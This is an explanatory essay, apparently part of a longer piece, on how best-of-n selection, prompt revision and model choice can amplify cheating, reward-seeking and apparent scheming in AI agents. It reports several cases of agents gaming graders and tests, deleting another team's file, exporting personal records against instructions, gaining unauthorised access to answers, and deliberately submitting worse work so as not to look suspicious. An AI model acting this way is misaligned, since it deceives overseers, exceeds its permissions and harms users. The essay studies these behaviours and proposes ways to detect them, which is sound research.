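The most recent rates come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines its figures with others that Faisal reports. The last column is the highest share that best-of-8 could produce, which would occur if the selector picked a cheating run whenever there was one.

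| Model | Runs with cheating | Ceiling with best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 6% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 28% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 81% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | almost 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | almost 100% |

A model reaches the ceiling only if it cheats equally often in every scenario. Gemini 4 Neon could also have an 8% cheating rate because it always cheats in two scenarios and never in the other 23. Selection would then have no variation within a scenario to act on, and the rate would stay at 8%.

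The uncertainty is large, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, which is at least careless but may not fool any scorer. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it sells private ones to AI developers.

Other tests give quite different rates. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). In hacking exercises with explicit rules, five models cheated in between 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (GPT-5.4) of runs, according to The Decoder. These models are older than the ones at the top of Gray Swan's list, and the tasks are different, so comparing the two sets of numbers can't show whether models have improved.

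### What training does to motives

Training can change both how often a model produces an exploit and why. Selection within a run can favour candidates that come from a particular motive, but it doesn't make that motive more common in the model.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for one such motive. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, where the grader is whatever scores its outputs. This is hard to observe, because an honest model and a reward-seeking one behave alike whenever the grader rewards honest work. Their method separates the two:

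1. Write two matching sets of false documents in the style of ordinary training text. In one, the grader rewards completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses the two.
2. Train one copy of the model on each set.
3. Give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

They taught the beliefs through training because a model might disbelieve the same claims in a prompt, or recognise them as a test.

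The models were checkpoints, saved copies from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3, without safety training. In one task the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete the job only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
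| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly followed the grader's preference on harmless matters, such as which kind of loop to use. When the conflict in the documents was between users and developers, with no grader involved, the models' behavior changed little over the run. In a separate test, training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

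This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made one model more responsive to its grader, but the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The method can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses it to get something else, such as avoiding further modification.

An honest model often gets the same reward as a reward-seeking one. Where the two behave alike, the covariance in Price's equation is zero and selection can't distinguish them. They behave differently where the grader is wrong. A model that has learned one trick, such as special-casing dates, gains only in the environments where that trick works, while a model that works out what each grader rewards can gain in all of them. If a hundred environments each have a different flaw, reward-seeking gets a hundred times as many chances of reinforcement as any single trick. Højmark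 and colleagues expect further training to strengthen reward-seeking for this reason.

Alex Turner disputed a stronger version of this idea in the 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. He argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that a model needn't come to want reward, or even have a concept of it. For example, rewarding the patch with the leap-year special case could strengthen a habit of excluding awkward values, a habit of reading the tests closely, or a desire to pass them. All three lead to the same code, so one reward can't favour any of them over the others. Which one grows stronger depends on what the model was already inclined to do and on its other tasks.

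In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the behavioral selection model, which is compatible with both views. In this model, a pattern of thought gains influence to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets the pattern selected. Wanting reward does this, as do a patchwork of narrower drives that happen to score well and a long-term goal that leads the AI to behave well in training to keep its influence. Since all three can earn equally high rewards, the AI's starting tendencies help determine which of them develops.

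The o3 results count against the idea that models never learn to track reward. They don't contradict Turner's main claim that reward-seeking is a possible outcome of training but not what reward produces by definition. The same test on an early checkpoint found much less reward-seeking.

### What survives from one deployment to the next

A company that runs agents may revise a prompt after a bad week, keep the notes that agents save, or switch to a model with better test results. Each decision selects among versions, and every later run starts from the result.

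An exploit can persist in a prompt without any change to the weights. Wahi describes a system that revised its own prompts to satisfy a judging model. One revision added vocabulary the judge favoured. The share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change. The revision would have affected every answer written under the new prompt, whereas a single best-of-n choice affects only one.

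Prompts also have no equivalent of the n-fold bound. Limiting the length of edits doesn't limit their effect, because one added sentence can change a model's behaviour completely and a long addition may do nothing. The same is true of saved memories, as the copying of exploits through a shared record showed. A scaffold carries traits in its code, so a rule that reruns failed tests until they pass will keep admitting broken patches whichever model the company uses.

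Selection across deployments is noisy because each comparison rests on few results. Suppose a company tries two prompts on 100 tasks each. Both pass 50% of tasks honestly, but one also passes another 5% through exploits. The company will choose the exploiting prompt only about 76% of the time. The average exploit rate across the two prompts is 2.5% and the expected rate after the choice is 3.8%, so the selection term in the Price equation is 1.3 points. Detecting the five-point difference reliably would take about 1,600 runs of each prompt. A company that revises its prompt once a month makes twelve such choices a year, while an agent with turn-level selection can make forty in one run.

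Choosing a model for release is a noisy filter too. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its models later showed. The filter may also be biased, because a reward-seeking model that recognises a safety test has a reason to do well on it. Højmark and colleagues describe transcripts in which models treated a conflict between user and grader as a test and sided with the user for that reason. Selecting models by their safety scores could then favour reward-seeking, which the tests are meant to exclude.

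One advantage of selection across deployments is that the people affected by the work can take part. Users complain about software that fails, and a company may drop the prompt or model that produced it. But this removes only failures that users notice. Many people will enter a date in 2000, so the leap-year half rule would soon draw complaints, while the special case could go unnoticed until 2100.

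Changes to text are easier to inspect and undo than changes to weights. A company can compare two versions of a prompt line by line and restore the old one within minutes. Wahi proposes planting a test case whose official answer is deliberately wrong. A system that reasons normally should fail it, so a pass suggests the system has seen the answers.

A prompt change is harder to undo when the three kinds of selection combine. Suppose a revised prompt raises the exploit rate from 0.1% to 0.4%. Best-of-8 then raises it to as much as 3.2%, or 32 times the original rate. If the developer trains the next model to reproduce those outputs without the prompt, restoring the old prompt will no longer help, because the model's base rate is now up to 3.2%.

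## Can selection within a run make undirected errors look strategic?

Selection within a run can make undirected errors look strategic if many small deviations each raise the score. It explains elaborate plans poorly, especially plans that give up some score now for a later benefit. Researchers have run some of the tests that would distinguish selection from actual strategy, but not all of them on one agent.

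Scheming means pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to comply. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the goal is misaligned and the model hides its true abilities as well as its objectives. Incoherence means making errors that serve no goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued in a blog post that an AI could go wrong in this way too, as people often do.

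### The argument

1. A model's deviations from its task vary from sample to sample and have no common aim.
2. Some of these deviations happen to raise the score.
3. The scaffold keeps those and discards the rest.
4. What the scaffold keeps shapes later candidates, so deviations that raise the score accumulate.
5. People who read the record of the run see mostly what the scaffold kept.
6. The record can therefore look like a plan to satisfy the scorer, even though no step was part of one.

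Suppose an agent takes ten turns, and each proposed action is equally likely to lean towards the scorer's blind spots or away from them. Without selection, all ten actions lean towards the blind spots in one run out of 1,024. With eight candidates per turn and a selector that prefers actions leaning that way, all ten do so in 96% of runs. Someone who never saw the 70 discarded proposals might reasonably conclude that the agent was targeting the blind spots on purpose.

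Selection can also make a model appear to hide its reasons. Suppose nine in ten special-case patches for the leap-year bug carry a comment saying that the tests only check 1900, and a reviewing model rejects every patch with such a comment. None of the special-case patches that reach the user will then have the comment, even though the model included it in most of the ones it wrote.

### Are the errors undirected?

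The main evidence for the first premise comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Incoherence here is variance's share of the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes have nothing in common.

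They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models. On coding tasks, they recorded which unit tests each attempt passed. Incoherence rose with the number of actions, even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. The longer and shorter attempts had similar average scores. Part of the rise may come from the tasks, since a long chain of reasoning can lead to a wider range of answers than a short one.

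Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They add that their method needs a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can measure about hidden objectives. Much longer runs also fail erratically. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, capable models running a simulated vending-machine business made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs that fell into a loop and rarely recovered, and these failures didn't correlate with the context window filling up.

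*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this measure isn't what people usually mean by incoherence. A broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent, and a model with tiny errors can count as very incoherent. In a reply, one of the Hot Mess researchers agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and said they had not studied whether errors within a single transcript are correlated.

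This gap matters because a strategy would appear as related errors within one run. If an agent deceived its user in a different way each time, its errors could vary widely between runs and count as incoherent, even though each run followed a plan.

Other experiments found errors with a clear direction. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents twelve consecutive coding jobs and a rule to follow throughout, with code comments containing arguments for breaking the rule. When the rule favoured speed and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini went from no violations to breaking the rule in every run by the ninth job, but it rarely broke a rule that favoured security.

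The agents worked without a selector, so selection can't explain the direction of their errors. Their behavior also doesn't look like scheming, since at least one model, Grok Code Fast 1, told the user that it had exported personal records without anonymizing them, against its instructions.

### Averaging and selecting

Hägele and colleagues also tested the effect of combining samples. They drew 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities it gave each option across groups of up to 32 answers. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same.

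Selecting one sample has a different effect. Suppose a model's output misses its target by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer wrongly prefers outputs that miss by more in the same direction. If the errors are normally distributed, the results are:

| Output | Bias | Variance | Total error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 80% |
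| Average of eight | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 33% |
| Highest-scoring of eight | 1.92 | 0.37 | 4.07 | 9% |

Averaging and selection both make the errors more consistent. Averaging does this because random errors in different directions cancel. Selection picks the sample whose random error scores highest, so variation between samples becomes bias in the output. Most of this model's errors are random, yet after selection they look almost entirely systematic. A scorer that gave smaller errors higher scores would reduce both bias and variance.

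Agents can rarely average their samples. Hägele and colleagues call averaging impractical when actions change the world irreversibly, and two shell commands have no average. A scaffold can still choose between the two commands, so agents mostly use extra samples for selection, which can turn scattered errors into bias.

### Do deviations accumulate?

The remaining premises hold only in some settings. Many tasks offer no easy exploit, and in the command-line experiment by Bhandari and colleagues, selectors did not make exploits more common. The fifth premise depends on what the scaffold logs, since people can read the discarded candidates if the scaffold saves them.

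The best evidence that a deviation can shape later behaviour comes from experiments on goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal. Arike and colleagues had agents manage a simulated investment fund. The agents' overall goal was to reduce emissions, but they were to pursue profit first as a means to it. The longer the profit phase lasted, the worse most agents were at switching back to reducing emissions.

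To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same total length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agent's own past responses with random text, drift increased with the number of such responses. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant. When GPT-4o mini was asked what goal it was pursuing in the hardest setting, its answer was usually close to the wrong goal, so copying can look like a change of goal even in the model's own account.

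Newer models resist this better when their context contains no earlier drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift in newer models after 30 steps of pressure to abandon their goal. But when the models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal. So if a selector puts a deviation into the context, some models that would not have started it will probably continue it.

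Agents don't inevitably drift from their task over long runs, however. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents spent hours building browser games, and a language model judged that 96% to 100% of each agent's sampled actions still served the task, with no decline late in the run. Agents did depart from their first plans, but almost always to do other work that served the task.

### Where does the optimisation happen?

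If a record looks optimised for the scorer, some process must have optimised it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally for options that score high on an objective it represents. Good results alone don't show that a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because its designer searched for a good design, but the cap itself does no searching.

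By this definition, a model that isn't an optimizer can be part of one. The model supplies the options, the scorer supplies the objective, and the scaffold does the searching. Hubinger and colleagues similarly describe chess and Go programs as hard-coded tree search combined with learned heuristics. They also distinguish the objective that a system's behaviour seems to pursue from any objective it uses internally. A model in a scaffold can seem to pursue a high score without having that objective itself.

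Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* argues that this definition leaves out another kind of optimisation. A selection process tries many options, gets feedback on each, and outputs one. A control process follows a single path and has to choose each step well. A guided missile, for example, can steer towards a target without comparing alternative routes. So a model might steer towards a goal even if it never searches through options.

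In Demski's terms, best-of-n over whole attempts is a filter, which is weaker than population search because it selects only once. Turn-level best-of-n is a controller with a selection process inside it, like a chess program that compares many moves but can play only one. Demski suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. Analysing an agent's run as selection would mean looking at the discarded candidates, while analysing it as control would mean looking at how the agent responds when something blocks its path.

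Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of possibilities. Choosing one of eight candidates supplies at most 3 bits, while picking out one particular 100-token patch from all possible strings takes about 1,660 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Many different patches would work, so the real requirement is lower, but nearly all of the optimisation still comes from the model rather than the selection step. Those 3 bits can still matter a great deal when the model is equally likely to write an honest patch or an exploit.

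### How elaborate a plan can selection produce?

Selection can do little in a short run, since best-of-five can't make any deviation more than five times as likely. Long runs offer many more opportunities. In *3D GameDev Arena*, the median number of model calls per game ranged from 601 to 1,645, depending on the model and the size of the task. If each call had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a particular harmful action, sampling eight candidates per call and always selecting that action when it appeared would raise the share of 1,645-call runs containing it from 15% to 73%.

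Even a long run is very unlikely to complete an elaborate plan if each step happens by chance. In the earlier example, a three-action exploit with a 1% chance at each step succeeded in less than one run in 2,000, even with a selector that always favoured it. A plan with ten such steps would succeed about once in 130 billion runs. The selector would also have to score each step highly before the plan produced any benefit, and a scorer that rewards immediate progress would discard many of the early steps.

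Some reported behaviour is hard to explain by selection. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Selecting for higher scores would have made that choice less likely.

One reply is that capable models propose whole plans, so a single candidate can contain all ten steps. This makes strategic-looking runs much more likely, but the errors are no longer undirected, because the model did the planning. A weaker claim could still hold. A model with no settled goal might propose plans for many different ends, and the scaffold might repeatedly choose those that score well. The model would be doing real planning, but the consistency across the run would come from the scaffold. This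 seems a more plausible account of capable agents than one in which they act at random.

Another objection is that a pattern produced by selection should disappear in the next run, which starts with the same model and an empty context, whereas a goal in the model's weights could reappear. But saved notes could carry the pattern over. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found that every tested model used its tools worse with biased memories than with neutral ones, and that a small fraction of biased memories could have nearly the full effect. A fair comparison between runs would have to delete the notes too.

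### Tests that could tell them apart

The two explanations make different predictions:

| Test | If selection produced the pattern | If the model pursues a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among candidates at random | The pattern mostly disappears | The pattern remains |
| Read the discarded candidates | They deviate in many directions | Most lean the same way |
| Change the scorer in mid-run without telling the model | The pattern shifts to suit the new scorer | The model's proposals keep their old aim |
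| Change whether the model believes it is being observed | The proposals stay the same | Deviations become more common when it feels unobserved |

Bhandari and colleagues compared agents with and without selection, but they counted exploits and did not examine whether separate actions fitted together into a plan. A pattern that remains after the selector is removed isn't proof of scheming. For example, the goal-drift agents had no selector, but copying their own past behaviour could still make them follow the wrong goal consistently.

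The discarded candidates could reveal a lot about whether a run's apparent strategy comes from the model or from the selector. With eight candidates at each of 40 turns, the scaffold discards 280 proposals. If half of all proposals lean towards the scorer's blind spots and the selector picks one of those every time, about 120 of the discarded proposals (43%) will also lean that way. If 90% of all proposals lean that way, the figure is about 248 (89%). Proposals from before the first kept deviation are the best evidence, because later ones may copy it.

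Bhandari and colleagues describe individual rejected actions, but nobody appears to have published a count of this kind. Reading the model's reasoning would help but wouldn't settle the matter. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so some of those actions came without any stated reasoning about the grader.

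The closest experiment to changing the scorer within a run is by Menon and colleagues, who rewrote the agent's instructions after 15 steps to change its goal from profit to low emissions. GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning version mostly switched, but its standard version and Qwen3-235B kept pursuing profit. Copying from the context could look like a model protecting its old goal, because either would keep the model pursuing profit.

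Højmark and colleagues changed what separate copies of a model believed about the grader, and the later o3 checkpoint's behaviour followed those beliefs closely. Neither experiment changed a selector during a run. A researcher could give the judging model new instructions at turn 20 and leave the agent's instructions alone. In another group of runs, the researcher would falsely tell the agent that the judge's instructions had changed. Comparing the two groups would separate the selector's influence from the agent's response to its beliefs.

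*SchemeArena* (2026) examines whether models, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scheme less when they are aware of being monitored. It also examines whether they can take scheming actions without any sign of scheming in their reasoning. If an agent's scaffold discards whatever a monitor flags, monitored runs will look cleaner even when the model proposes the same actions. The monitor should therefore record its verdicts without influencing which candidates survive, and the comparison between monitored and unmonitored runs should use all the proposals. Even then, a model that recognises the test may behave well for that reason, so finding no difference would be only weak evidence against scheming.
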